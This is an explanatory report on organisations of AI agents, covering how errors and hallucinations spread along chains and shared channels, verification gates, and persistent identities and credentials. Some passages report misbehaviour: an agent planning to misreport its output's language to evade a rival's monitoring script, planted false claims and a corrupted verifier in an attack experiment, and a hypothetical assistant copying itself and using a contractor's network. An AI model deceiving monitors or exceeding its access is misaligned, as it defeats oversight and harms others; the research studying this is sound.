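# Organisations of AI Agents with Persistent Identities and Auditable Message Buses: Do They Limit Error Propagation and Collective Hallucination?

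## What an organisation of AI agents is, and the argument for identities, records and checks

An organisation of AI agents is a group of programs, each built around a language model, that divide a job among themselves and pass their results to one another. Companies use such groups for research, programming and office work, and some of the groups run for days or months. As in a human office, one member can get a fact wrong, another can rely on it, and a few steps later the mistake can end up in a finished, approved document.

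One family of designs tries to limit this with measures familiar from office management and accounting. Each agent has a lasting name, to which its messages and actions stay attached, and a store of notes from earlier work. Agents communicate through a message bus, a shared service that carries their messages and, in these designs, keeps a permanent copy. They also check one another's output before anybody builds on it. It is an open question how far these measures stop mistakes from spreading, and how far they only help people find out afterwards what went wrong.

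### Agents, contexts and sessions

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A programmer turns it into an agent by giving it tools and running it in a loop. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or search the web, and the surrounding software carries it out and appends the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request, and this repeats until it stops. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). Ordinary automation follows a fixed plan, whereas an agent chooses its own next step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents can therefore handle more variety, but often less reliably.

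An agent can draw only on what its model learned in training and on its context, which consists of its instructions, the messages it has received and the results its tools have returned so far. The context has a maximum size, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Even below that limit, models get worse at retrieving a fact from their context as the context grows, which Anthropic calls context rot.

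A session is one continuous run of an agent. When it ends, any context that wasn't saved elsewhere is lost. Anthropic's engineers wrote, in a post quoted by the news site VentureBeat, that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." They had seen this cause two problems on long programming jobs. Sometimes an agent ran out of context in the middle of its work, and the next one had to guess what had happened. At other times an agent in a later session saw that much of the software already existed and declared the job finished. The usual remedy is a memory record, which is stored text or data that the agent or its successor reads in later sessions.

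Handing work to another agent is a lot like handing it to a later session. The sender writes a message, and the software places its text in the receiver's context. The receiver doesn't see the pages the sender read, the alternatives it rejected or any doubts it expressed unless the sender writes them down. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. People use sub-agents because this keeps the main agent's context clear, but it also separates conclusions from their evidence.

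Models also hallucinate, which means they make fluent statements that are false or that their evidence does not support. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes statements that conflict with verifiable facts from statements that depart from the user's input. It argues that the problem is worse for agents than for chatbots, because false statements in early steps can carry over into later ones and accumulate.

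### Who sees what

The way a group of agents is arranged determines which text each agent sees. Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work, assigns the parts to other agents (the workers) and collects the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such system. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the software truncates contexts over 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five, which search in parallel, each with its own context. The lead agent combines their findings, and a separate agent adds the citations. On the company's internal test, this group outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, though multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

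In early versions of the system, the lead agent gave vague instructions. When it asked simply for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Reid and colleagues explain that workers rarely correct such mistakes because they generally cannot see the whole task, so a bad division of the work affects everything downstream.

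In a pipeline, each agent works on the output of the one before. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends this for jobs that split cleanly into fixed steps, with optional gates between steps. A gate blocks an output until it passes a required check. Without gates, the last agent may have no information about what the first one read.

Peers on a shared channel have no boss and no fixed order. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes the group chat in AutoGen, a framework for building groups of agents. Every message joins a history that all the agents can read, and the system uses that history to pick the next speaker. Any agent can therefore see a mistake in the history, but may also adopt it. Reid and colleagues regard such loosely organised groups as highly susceptible to groupthink and to reinforcing hallucinations.

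### A misread quote

Suppose a company asks a pipeline of four agents for a report on replacing the cooling unit in a warehouse. A supplier has sent a PDF quoting 48,000 euros for the equipment.

The research agent opens the PDF, misreads the price, and sends the next agent a message containing the line "Equipment, supplier's quote: 84,000 euros". The error is easiest to catch at this point, because the correct number is still in the research agent's context and anyone who compares the message with the PDF will see the difference.

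The analysis agent receives the message but not the PDF. It adds 12,000 euros for installation and 10% for contingencies to get a budget of 105,600 euros. With the right price, the budget would have been 66,000 euros. Checking the sums won't reveal the error because the arithmetic is correct, and 84,000 euros is a believable price for a cooling unit.

A better analysis agent could have noticed the mistake only if something else in the message had conflicted with the number. If the research agent had also copied out the separate items, 30,000 for the unit and 18,000 for the controls, the total would not have added up. The message as sent contained what Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, calls a "redundancy-free leaf error", meaning that no other fact in it implied the right value, so no reader could restore it from the message alone. Zeng sent short briefs along chains of six agents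 and replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third agent. The wrong name was still there at the end in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the message format. The model in that test was small, with 1.5 billion parameters. A much stronger model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts over six steps, but Zeng did not test it with the planted error. A model that copies facts accurately would presumably copy a wrong price just as accurately.

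The writing agent then turns the budget into prose: "The project will cost roughly 105,000 euros, most of it for equipment." This sentence leaves out the figure of 84,000, so a reader who knows the real quote would have to subtract the contingency, then the installation, and compare the remainder with 48,000 to catch the error. Few people do that while reading a report. The sentence also leaves out the words "supplier's quote", so it no longer points to a document that anyone could look up.

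The review agent comes last, with the report and the budget in its context. It approves the report because the totals agree and the prose is clear. Only one of the four agents that handled the figure looked at the quote, but none objected, and to a manager that looks like confirmation. The approval also gives people a reason not to check again.

Researchers call this error propagation, meaning that other agents reuse one agent's wrong output as if it were correct. On a shared channel, the review agent would have seen the figure of 84,000 in the history, but it would still have needed the PDF. Reid and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, in which a manufacturer's forecasting agent reads "10.5K" on a bar chart as "105K", and three other agents order the materials, rearrange the factory and book the trucks. In their account, a human colleague might have questioned the number, whereas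 an agent typically accepts it. They also note that agents that vote or average their answers can cancel out individual errors. Measurements are needed to show which effect is stronger in practice.

### Blackboards, subscriptions and the message pool

Shared records for cooperating programs are much older than language models. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program made of specialist modules that did not call one another directly. Each module monitored a common data structure, the blackboard, and posted hypotheses there about syllables, words or phrases for other modules to support or revise. Publish-and-subscribe messaging grew out of work on distributed computing in the 1980s. A sender posts a message under a topic, and the system delivers it to every program subscribed to that topic, so sender and receiver need not refer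 to each other directly. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) applied much the same ideas to language models. Its system imitates a software company with five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester. The agents publish structured documents to a shared message pool, and each subscribes only to the kinds of message its role needs, because sending everything to everyone would overload them. According to *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), each role in the original release waits for a fixed type of message from upstream and then acts, so the agents in effect form a pipeline. An analysis agent with such a subscription would see no more of the supplier's PDF than before.

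### Five premises

The argument for identities, records and checks comes down to five claims. Any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. Unchecked errors spread. Hong and colleagues start from this complaint, and blame "cascading hallucinations" on the naive chaining of language models. *Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management* (2026), which presents a system called EnviSmart, puts the point as a formula. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, and a single failure spoils the result, the whole chain succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 95% per step, ten steps all come out right about 60% of the time. The formula assumes that no later step ever repairs an earlier one.

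2. A lasting identity lets others judge a source. A persistent identity is a stable identifier for one agent that lasts across sessions. If the research agent has misread two quotes before, and somebody has recorded this against its name, the analysis agent has a reason to ask for the PDF this time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers fine enough to tell apart two otherwise identical copies of an agent. The purpose there is to trace actions, which is less than this premise needs. To judge a source one also needs its track record, and the record has to be some guide to the next answer.

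3. Lasting memory preserves what was learnt. Suppose a person catches the misreading, and the research agent saves a note that this supplier's price tables are easy to misread. Next month's session can start from that note. If nobody catches it, the note may instead give the price of a cooling unit as 84,000 euros.

4. A shared record makes claims visible and traceable. Ideally the record is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but allows no changes or deletions. It should hold the provenance of each claim: who made it, when, and from which evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what to log whenever one agent calls on another, namely the caller's identity, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds intermediate outputs and relevant context. With a good log, an investigator could walk back from the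 105,600 euros to the 84,000, and from there to a message that the research agent sent at, say, 10:14. That settles who wrote the number and how it travelled. The price is still 48,000, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* list has no entry for the evidence that would reveal it.

5. Peers will check claims and catch mistakes their authors missed. This is cross-verification, the checking of one agent's output by another. In EnviSmart, agents cannot publish their work until independent checks have passed, and the same kind of formula now works in the designer's favour. If each of $k$ checks catches an error with probability $q$, the error survives them all with probability $(1-q)^k$. Three checks that each catch 80% of errors would let through 0.8%.

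That last figure holds only if the checks fail independently. Reid and colleagues warn that agents with the same underlying model tend to share blind spots, so when one agent misses an error, the next is more likely to miss it too. The review agent had almost no chance of catching the misread quote because it never had the PDF, and ten more reviewers with the same two documents would not have helped. The argument therefore depends largely on the fifth premise, because names, notes and logs lead to a correction only when some agent or person uses them to get back to the quote.

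In the first versions of MetaGPT, the review step missed errors in the code, which Hong and colleagues attributed to hallucination. They then had the engineer agent run its code against tests and fix what failed, with up to three retries. The share of problems solved on one set of programming tasks rose by 5.4 percentage points.

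## How errors spread between agents, and when they shrink instead

The argument for identities, records and checks starts from the claim that unchecked errors spread. The warehouse example only illustrates how that could happen. Some researchers who measured errors as agents passed work to one another found that groups make more errors than one agent working alone, while others found that errors faded along the way. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "propagation" and "amplification" loosely for several different things.

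### Four things that can happen to a wrong price

The warehouse quote is an example of error propagation. To show that an error has propagated, an investigator has to follow a particular claim from one agent to the next.

The error amplification factor is a group's error rate divided by a single agent's error rate on the same jobs. Suppose the company has a single agent prepare a hundred such budgets and five are wrong, then gives the same hundred jobs to the four-agent pipeline and twelve are wrong. The factor is 12 divided by 5, or 2.4. If the pipeline had also got five wrong, the factor would be 1, even if the wrong price had passed through all four agents every time. A factor below 1 means that the group removes more errors than it adds.

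Agents can make correlated errors without exchanging messages. Suppose the company gives the PDF to three research agents that work separately. The scan is poor, all three agents run on the same model, and all three misread the price as 84,000. A majority vote would then confirm the wrong price.

Collective hallucination is a state that a group can reach through propagation or through correlated errors. For example, the research agent might post 84,000 on a shared channel. The analysis agent replies that the figure fits its budget, and the writing agent adds that two colleagues have now confirmed it. Anyone who joins the channel at this point sees several agents agreeing, although neither the analysis agent nor the writing agent has opened the PDF.

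### A short calculation

The usual reason for expecting groups to multiply errors is the EnviSmart formula, in which a chain succeeds only if every step does. The same reasoning gives the chance of failure. If $n$ agents each do one part of a job, and each independently makes an error with probability $p$, the job fails with probability

$$F = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With ten agents and a 5% error rate, that is 40.1%, or 8.0 times the error rate of one agent.

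Now put a gate after each agent. The gate catches a share $d$ of errors, and the agent fixes whatever the gate catches. Each agent then leaves a surviving error with probability $p(1-d)$, and the job fails with probability

$$F_{\text{gate}} = 1-(1-p(1-d))^n.$$

If the gates catch three quarters of errors ($d=0.75$), the surviving error rate per agent is 1.25% and the job fails 11.8% of the time, 2.4 times the rate of a single agent without gates. When $p$ is small, this factor is roughly $n(1-d)$, so ten agents need gates that catch about 90% of errors to match that single agent.

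These numbers depend on several assumptions, and the choice of baseline may matter most. The factor of 8.0 compares a ten-part job with a single part. If one agent did all ten parts, with a 5% chance of failure on each, it would also fail 40.1% of the time and the factor would be 1. In this model, the failure rate rises with the number of parts, and dividing them among agents does not raise it further.

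The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If all ten agents always erred together, the job would fail only 5% of the time, so the formula can overstate how often something goes wrong. Correlation is harmful at the gates, because a checker that shares the author's blind spots catches fewer errors. If $d$ falls from 0.75 to 0.25, failures rise from 11.8% to 31.8%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proves bounds on how far redundant checks can suppress errors, allowing for correlation between the ways the checks fail.

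In the model, gates never reject correct work and are equally effective at every stage of the pipeline. In practice, errors can become harder to detect further down a pipeline, much as the warehouse report's prose obscured the figure of 84,000.

Finally, in the formula, any surviving error spoils the result. If three agents instead each do the whole job and the majority wins, the result is wrong only when at least two of them err in the same way. If each agent errs 5% of the time, independently of the others, that happens at most about 0.7% of the time. Whether errors grow or shrink can therefore depend on how the system combines the agents' work.

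### Groups against a single agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement of agents and a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule). The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts and about the same reasoning budget, so that a group of agents could not score higher just by reasoning more.

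One of the five arrangements was a single agent. In the independent arrangement, three agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised one, an orchestrator directed three workers for up to five rounds and checked their outputs before combining them. In the decentralised one, three agents debated for three rounds. The hybrid arrangement combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between workers.

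| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failure rate divided by single agent's | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column is calculated from the second. Kim and colleagues define a task-level factor as the share of tasks a group fails divided by the share a single agent fails. A single agent failed 53.4% of tasks and the independent agents failed 63.0%, which gives 1.18. In their text, they report a range of about 1.1 to 1.3, though the average success rates they report give values closer to 1 for most arrangements.

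The paper defines the trace-level factor as "how much extra computational work arises from inter-agent coordination failures" and estimates it from the tokens in the execution traces, the logs of what each agent wrote and did. The main text gives no formula. Roughly, an agent that follows a bad lead for twenty steps and still finds the right answer would raise the trace-level factor but not the task-level factor, while a wrong digit in the last line would make the task fail but add almost nothing to the trace.

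The figure of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates, so it is a misreading to say that independent agents make seventeen times as many mistakes. No group can fail more than 100% of its tasks, so with a baseline failure rate of 53.4%, the largest possible task-level factor is 1.87. The task-level figure is the one that measures whether the final answers are right.

There are other reasons to treat 17.2 with care. The independent agents never read each other's messages, so none of them could adopt another's error. Kim and colleagues also recorded no coordination failures for this arrangement, so it is odd that it has by far the highest factor for work caused by such failures. When they predicted success from all their measures together, the trace-level factor alone had no significant effect (p = 0.658). It did have an effect in combination with the single agent's success rate, but this was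 no longer significant after they corrected for testing many predictors at once. They concluded that efficiency and overhead explained the differences between arrangements better than error propagation did.

The independent agents also give a rough test of the simple formula. If each of the three had failed as often as the single agent, and any failure had spoiled the joint answer, the group would have failed about 90% of tasks, but it failed 63%. Either many individual failures didn't spoil the joint answer or the agents tended to fail on the same tasks, and we can't tell which from the averages.

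The averages don't show how much results differed between benchmarks. On the finance benchmark, a single agent solved 34.9% of tasks and the centralised group 63.1%, a task-level factor of 0.57. On the Minecraft benchmark, the single agent solved 56.8%, the centralised group 28.2% and the independent agents 17.0%, for factors of 1.66 and 1.92. Judging by the logs, this is probably because the finance tasks split naturally and the Minecraft tasks did not. In finance, one agent could take regulatory news, another company filings and a third operations. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and finished. The group assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that every agent could already see, and used its budget on messages. The group could therefore do worse without any false claim spreading between agents.

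The finding that held up best under statistical checks is that groups help less once a single agent already succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The penalty for independent agents held up less well. In a test on three newer models held back for this purpose, which used only the web-browsing benchmark, independent agents did worse than one agent with GPT-5.2 but slightly better with both Gemini models.

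Kim and colleagues also counted factual errors directly, using automatic checks for each benchmark. Groups with an orchestrator or a debate made 22.7% fewer errors than a single agent, and independent agents made 4.6% more. An orchestrator cut omissions of earlier context by about two thirds but numerical errors by only about a quarter, so it may help less with an error like the warehouse price. Numerical errors rose in the hybrid groups, which Kim and colleagues attribute to rounding errors that spread. Checking removed some false statements, but the centralised groups still solved no more tasks overall than one agent did, evidently because agents also fail tasks for many reasons other than factual errors.

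### A chain in which the score fell

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports a different experiment, which seems to contradict the premise outright. It ran 500 short chains, half with two agents and half with three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. The ten topics ranged from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written, then wrote its own version of the answer.

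To score an answer, the software splits it into separate claims. It compares each claim with a list of reference facts, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and adds a penalty if the claim resembles known patterns of fabrication. A language model also classifies the claim as correct, unsupported, invented or contradictory. The software combines the two marks, giving more weight to the reference comparison when its matches are strong and consistent, and averages the results over all the claims. The final score lies between 0 and 1, but because it is an average of these combined marks, a score of 0.42 doesn't mean that 42% of the claims are false.

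In the three-agent chains the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Jamshidi and colleagues call the ratio, 0.64, an amplification factor. In two-agent chains it was 0.84. They also matched claims between neighbouring agents to see what became of each one:

| What the next agent did with the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected it | 35.2% |
| Preserved the hallucination | 21.3% |
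| Weakened it | 19.4% |
| Deleted it | 11.4% |
| Made it worse | 7.3% |
| Overcorrected it | 3.8% |
| Turned it into something else | 1.6% |

Correction was the most common outcome, and outright worsening was rare. But factual accuracy, measured separately as agreement with the reference facts, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the same three agents. The deletions and overcorrections help explain how the hallucination score can improve while accuracy declines. For example, if the second agent can't confirm a correct date and replaces it with "in the late first century", the answer has fewer risky claims, which can lower its hallucination score, but it also has less correct information.

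In this study, a single agent had an accuracy of 0.792, slightly higher than that of the three-agent chain, which added two editors. A single agent that first retrieved outside documents was the most accurate of the methods compared, at 0.815, though its hallucination score of 0.352 was higher than the chain's.

Part of the fall in the score may come from differences between the models rather than from editing. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average first-position score to six decimal places, and LLaMA's equals the third-position score exactly, so in the main experiment GPT-5.3 evidently always wrote first and LLaMA always wrote third. If the last model writes more cautiously than the others, the score will fall even if that model corrects no errors. A separate test varied the order. Chains that ended with LLaMA finished at 0.263 and 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished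 at 0.326 and 0.338. The scores for chains ending with GPT-5.3 are still below the 0.418 it averaged when it went first. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from reading earlier drafts, but less than the headline ratio suggests.

Scores also varied by topic. Photosynthesis averaged 0.265 and black holes 0.487, a gap larger than the whole drop along a three-agent chain. The authors concede that the score depends on how complete the reference list is, so the list may account for part of the gap.

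Jamshidi and colleagues describe the process with a small equation. Each agent inherits a share $\alpha$ of the previous agent's score and adds a fixed amount $\delta$ that comes from the question itself:

$$h_i = \alpha h_{i-1} + \delta.$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the score settles at $\delta/(1-\alpha)$. With made-up values of $\alpha=0.6$ and $\delta=0.1$, a score that starts at 0.42 falls to 0.35, then 0.31, and levels off at 0.25. Even a group that corrects well would keep some hallucination if the question is vague or lacks context. The paper leaves estimating $\alpha$ to future work, so nobody knows yet whether real chains follow this curve. It also describes plans to test chains of five and seven agents, and chains with planted errors, but reports no results for either.

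### Why both results can hold

Much of the conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. Kim and colleagues compare a group with a single agent on the same tasks and budget. Jamshidi and colleagues compare the last agent in a chain with the first, and each step in the chain uses more computation. A group can improve on its first draft and still do no better than a single agent given the whole budget.

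The quantities differ too. When the failure-rate calculation is applied to accuracy in the three-agent chains, the inaccurate share rises from 21.1% to 23.1%, a factor of about 1.1. That is close to the task-level figures of Kim and colleagues. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two studies score quite different things, but they don't disagree about correctness in the way a reader might infer from the figures 17.2 and 0.64.

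How the agents are arranged also matters. The independent agents with the factor of 17.2 never saw each other's work. Agents in the chains read everything that came before, which makes them more like the debating groups. Kim and colleagues also found fewer factual errors in the debating groups.

The most important difference for an organisation is probably what the later agents know. All ten topics in the chains are in any encyclopedia, so a model that reads a false statement about photosynthesis can compare it with what it learned in training, but no model learned the price of this cooling unit that way. Zeng's planted wrong name was the same sort of error, since nothing in the message contradicted it, and it survived to the end of most chains. Errors probably shrink where a later agent can check them against its training, documents or tests, and survive where it has only the previous agent's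 message. Neither study tested this directly.

A score that depends heavily on embedding similarity could also let the misread price through, even with the correct quote on the reference list. "The supplier quoted 84,000 euros" and "The supplier quoted 48,000 euros" are almost the same sentence, so their embeddings would probably be very close.

### False claims as an infection

Messages in a chain move in one direction, whereas agents on a shared channel can receive the same claim repeatedly from different agents. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) models this with ideas from epidemiology. Each agent is a point in a network, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the second reads the first's output. In each round, an agent's context consists of what its neighbours wrote in the round before.

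The model gives a probability that agent $i$ adopts a claim from agent $j$. The probability rises with the confidence attached to the claim and the strength of the connection between the agents, and falls the more they disagree. It does not depend on whether the claim is true, so a confident falsehood spreads as well as a confident fact. This describes the warehouse fairly well, but it is pessimistic for agents that can check claims.

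The adoption probabilities form a table, or matrix, $P$. If $H$ lists the rate of hallucinated claims for each agent, the next round's rates are

$$H^{(t+1)} = P\,H^{(t)} + \text{newly invented errors}.$$

Whether errors grow or fade depends on the size of $P$, which Jamshidi summarises with a reproduction number, the average number of further hallucinated contributions that one hallucinated claim causes. Suppose each of six agents reads two others and adopts a false claim from each with probability 0.4. The reproduction number is 0.8, and after five rounds only a third of the original error remains. If all six share a channel, each reads the other five and the reproduction number rises to 2.0. The error then doubles every round until the formula stops applying, since an agent's error cannot exceed 100%. In this model, a channel that everybody reads is riskier than a sparse network, unless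 reading more also makes agents better at spotting mistakes.

Jamshidi tested six agents, built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, on 1,317 questions over five rounds. Of these, 817 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 500 came from TriviaQA. There were three types of attack. In a seeded attack, one agent injected false claims in the first round. In a coordinated attack, two agents injected matching falsehoods. In the third, the attacker biased the verifier towards accepting unsupported claims.

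The defence has three parts. A verifier checks claims against outside evidence. Each agent has a trust weight that falls as its hallucination rate rises, so its vote counts for less in the final answer. The system switches off any agent whose hallucination rate passes a threshold.

| Condition | Hallucination rate without defence | With defence | Growth over the rounds without defence | With defence |
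|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.006 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Coordinated attack | 0.094 | 0.063 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Seeded attack | 0.128 | 0.081 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| Corrupted verifier | 0.145 | 0.094 | 1.45 | 1.12 |

In the paper's main result, the defence cut the hallucination rate from 0.118 to 0.072, or 39%, raised accuracy from 0.812 to 0.867, and lowered the growth factor from 1.34 to 1.08. The same numbers appear in Jamshidi's test of the defence's separate parts, which was run under attack. Without an attacker, the hallucination rate did not grow, and in another of the paper's tables it shrank, with a factor of 0.94. The experiment therefore shows that a group can spread planted lies, but it gives little support to the idea that honest mistakes grow on their own, at least on questions like these.

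The reported rise in "hallucination propagation resistance" from 0.882 to 0.928 is the same result as the 39% fall in the average hallucination rate, because the paper defines resistance as one minus that rate. The fall in the reproduction number from 1.08 to 0.81 also needs some caution. In the published procedure, the adoption formula also decides at random whether a neighbour's output reaches an agent at all, so the reproduction number seems to be partly a setting of the system.

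The undefended group also had a lower hallucination rate than the single agent, 0.118 against 0.131, a ratio of about 0.9. Its growth factor of 1.34 compares the group's last round with its first, and a reader who saw only that figure could wrongly conclude that the agents were better off alone.

How far a false claim spread under attack depended on the shape of the network. It reached about 2.1 of the six agents in a ring, where agents pass messages only to their neighbours, 4.8 in a fully connected group, and 5.6 in a scale-free network, where a few hubs connect to many others. An orchestrator is such a hub, which seems to conflict with the finding by Kim and colleagues that orchestrators reduce errors. The results probably differ because an orchestrator that checks messages before forwarding them can stop a false claim, while one that merely passes them on delivers it to every agent.

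The verifier was the most effective single part of the defence. Alone, it lowered the hallucination rate from 0.118 to 0.089, while trust weights alone lowered it to 0.097 and switching off agents alone to 0.104. The weights also depend on the verifier, since the system has to know which claims are false before it can tell which agents are unreliable. Of the three attacks, the one on the verifier was the most damaging, even with the rest of the defence in place. The strictest threshold gave the lowest hallucination rate, 0.061, but again not the highest accuracy. It switched off almost two of the six agents on average, and accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.841.

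Question-answering benchmarks are an easy test of whether agents can limit errors. The questions have known answers, and both sets had been public for years, so the models may have seen many of the answers in training. The verifier can consult outside evidence. The conversation ends after five rounds, nobody spends money based on the result, and the agents don't have to remember anything afterwards. The verifier could not settle 2,189 of the study's 85,022 claims (2.6%). That share would presumably be far higher in a company whose agents discuss supplier quotes and half-finished contracts, unless the verifier could open the files.

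## Persistent identity and what it tells a reader about a message

According to the second premise, a record of two misread quotes under the research agent's name helps the analysis agent judge the next price sent under that name. This works only if the name still refers to the same thing as when the record was made, and if the analysis agent acts on the record.

### Five things called identity

People use the word "identity" for at least five things, and an agent can keep one of them while losing another.

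A display name, such as "Research agent", is a text label on a message that other programs may be able to copy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes an experiment in which three agents were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust version report itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

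A stable identifier is a code that the system assigns to an agent and keeps across sessions. It distinguishes agents that share a display name. A credential, usually a cryptographic key, proves that the sender controls the identifier. Without a credential, another sender could copy the identifier as easily as a name.

A persona is the part of the prompt that describes the agent's role, for example "You are a careful analyst who reads suppliers' quotes." It affects how the model writes, but anyone can put the same persona in a different model's prompt.

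The last is continuity of model and memory, where the same model, with the same stored notes, is still doing the work. A track record mostly describes that model and its notes. The research agent misread the quotes because its model handled certain tables badly, so its record helps predict whether the next price will be right only if the model and notes haven't changed.

In *AI Identity*, a survey of identity standards, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. They point out that every part of an agent's configuration can change, and that no part is unique to one agent in the way a fingerprint is unique to one person.

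### Replaced, copied and renamed

If the company moves the research agent to a different model overnight and keeps its identifier, key, prompt and notes, every identity check still passes, but the two misreadings now count against a model that didn't make them. A good record would be more dangerous, because it would give readers reason to trust a model that has never read a quote. The company may not know about the change. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) used a model hosted by a commercial provider. Each response carried the name of the requested model, but the provider gave no fixed identifier for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

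Suppose the company copies the research agent so that there are ten. If all ten share one identifier, nobody can tell from it which copy misread the quote, which is why *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends telling identical copies apart for tracing. But with separate identifiers, nine of them start with no record, although all ten have the same model, prompt and notes. It therefore makes more sense to pool their records when judging reliability, at least until their notes diverge.

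A version of the same puzzle arises in law. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection and also consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The puzzle is whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts agents into lasting units with coherent goals. A reader of messages needs something slightly different from either, a unit whose past errors help to predict its future ones.

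Ten named agents may also run on one model. In one of Anthropic's tests, 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work in a code repository. An analysis agent may switch from the fourth agent to the seventh because the fourth has a bad record, but it gains nothing if all ten read tables badly.

### AG2's passport, résumé and skill file

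AG2, a framework descended from AutoGen, deals with some of these cases. Its *What Survives, Survives Exactly* describes a network in which a central program, the hub, delivers messages between agents and stores three records for each agent.

The passport holds the agent's name, owner, model provider, model and kind (agent, human or remote agent). When a team registers an agent, the hub also assigns an identifier, which it uses to route messages. Nobody can edit a passport, so to change the model or any other field, the team has to unregister the agent and register it again. The hub then issues a new identifier, and old conversations stay with the old one. AG2's reason is that the log "binds to the identity that spoke". An investigator can therefore tell which messages came before a declared change of model. However, the new agent starts with no record, even if the new model differs only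 slightly from the old one.

The rule has gaps, however. The passport doesn't list the agent's instructions or memory, so a team could rewrite both and keep the identifier. AG2's example code for reconnecting agents after the hub restarts looks up the stored passport by name and attaches a newly built agent to it. The code doesn't check that the new agent's model matches the one in the passport, so in that example, at least, the people running the system have to enforce the rule.

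The résumé can change. The team fills in claimed capabilities, fields of work, a summary and examples. The hub adds statistics from what it observes, recording for each capability the number of tasks, how many the agent completed, how many failed and the median time they took. When an agent looks for another agent that can search the web, the hub uses these statistics to rank the candidates. In AG2's example, an agent with 100 completed searches and a median time of 1.2 seconds ranks above a new agent.

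These statistics are harder to inflate than a self-description, but they don't measure whether an agent's claims are true. The research agent that reported 84,000 euros completed its task, so its résumé improved. A more careful agent that opened the PDF twice would have taken longer. The hub updates the statistics when a task ends, but people usually discover an error like this later.

The third record is a file called SKILL.md, which explains what the agent can do and how to ask for it. A web-search agent's file might state that the agent returns up to ten ranked results and accepts a country code. Other agents can load the file into their prompts as a manual, but the owner of the agent it describes normally writes it, and it contains no evidence of past performance.

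### How organisations issue credentials

According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. A service can't tell the research agent from the analysis agent if both use the same key.

One remedy is a workload identity, a short-lived credential for a running program. SPIFFE is a standard for these credentials, and the SPIRE software implements it. SPIRE runs a small program on each machine. When an agent's process asks for a credential, SPIRE checks properties such as the user account it runs under and the software image it started from, and compares them with the registered values. If they match, SPIRE issues a certificate. Two agents with certificates can then verify each other and communicate over an encrypted connection.

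That protects one connection, but a request may pass through several programs. A draft internet standard therefore adds a token that the agent must sign with a private key for each request, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. The draft also ties the agent's credential to the person or organisation that owns it. The Non-Human Identity Management Group, an industry body, wants a registry that names an owner for every identity, so that somebody is accountable for the agent. Companies can manage identities and their owners in a directory like those they already use for staff accounts. Microsoft sells one for agents, called Entra Agent ID.

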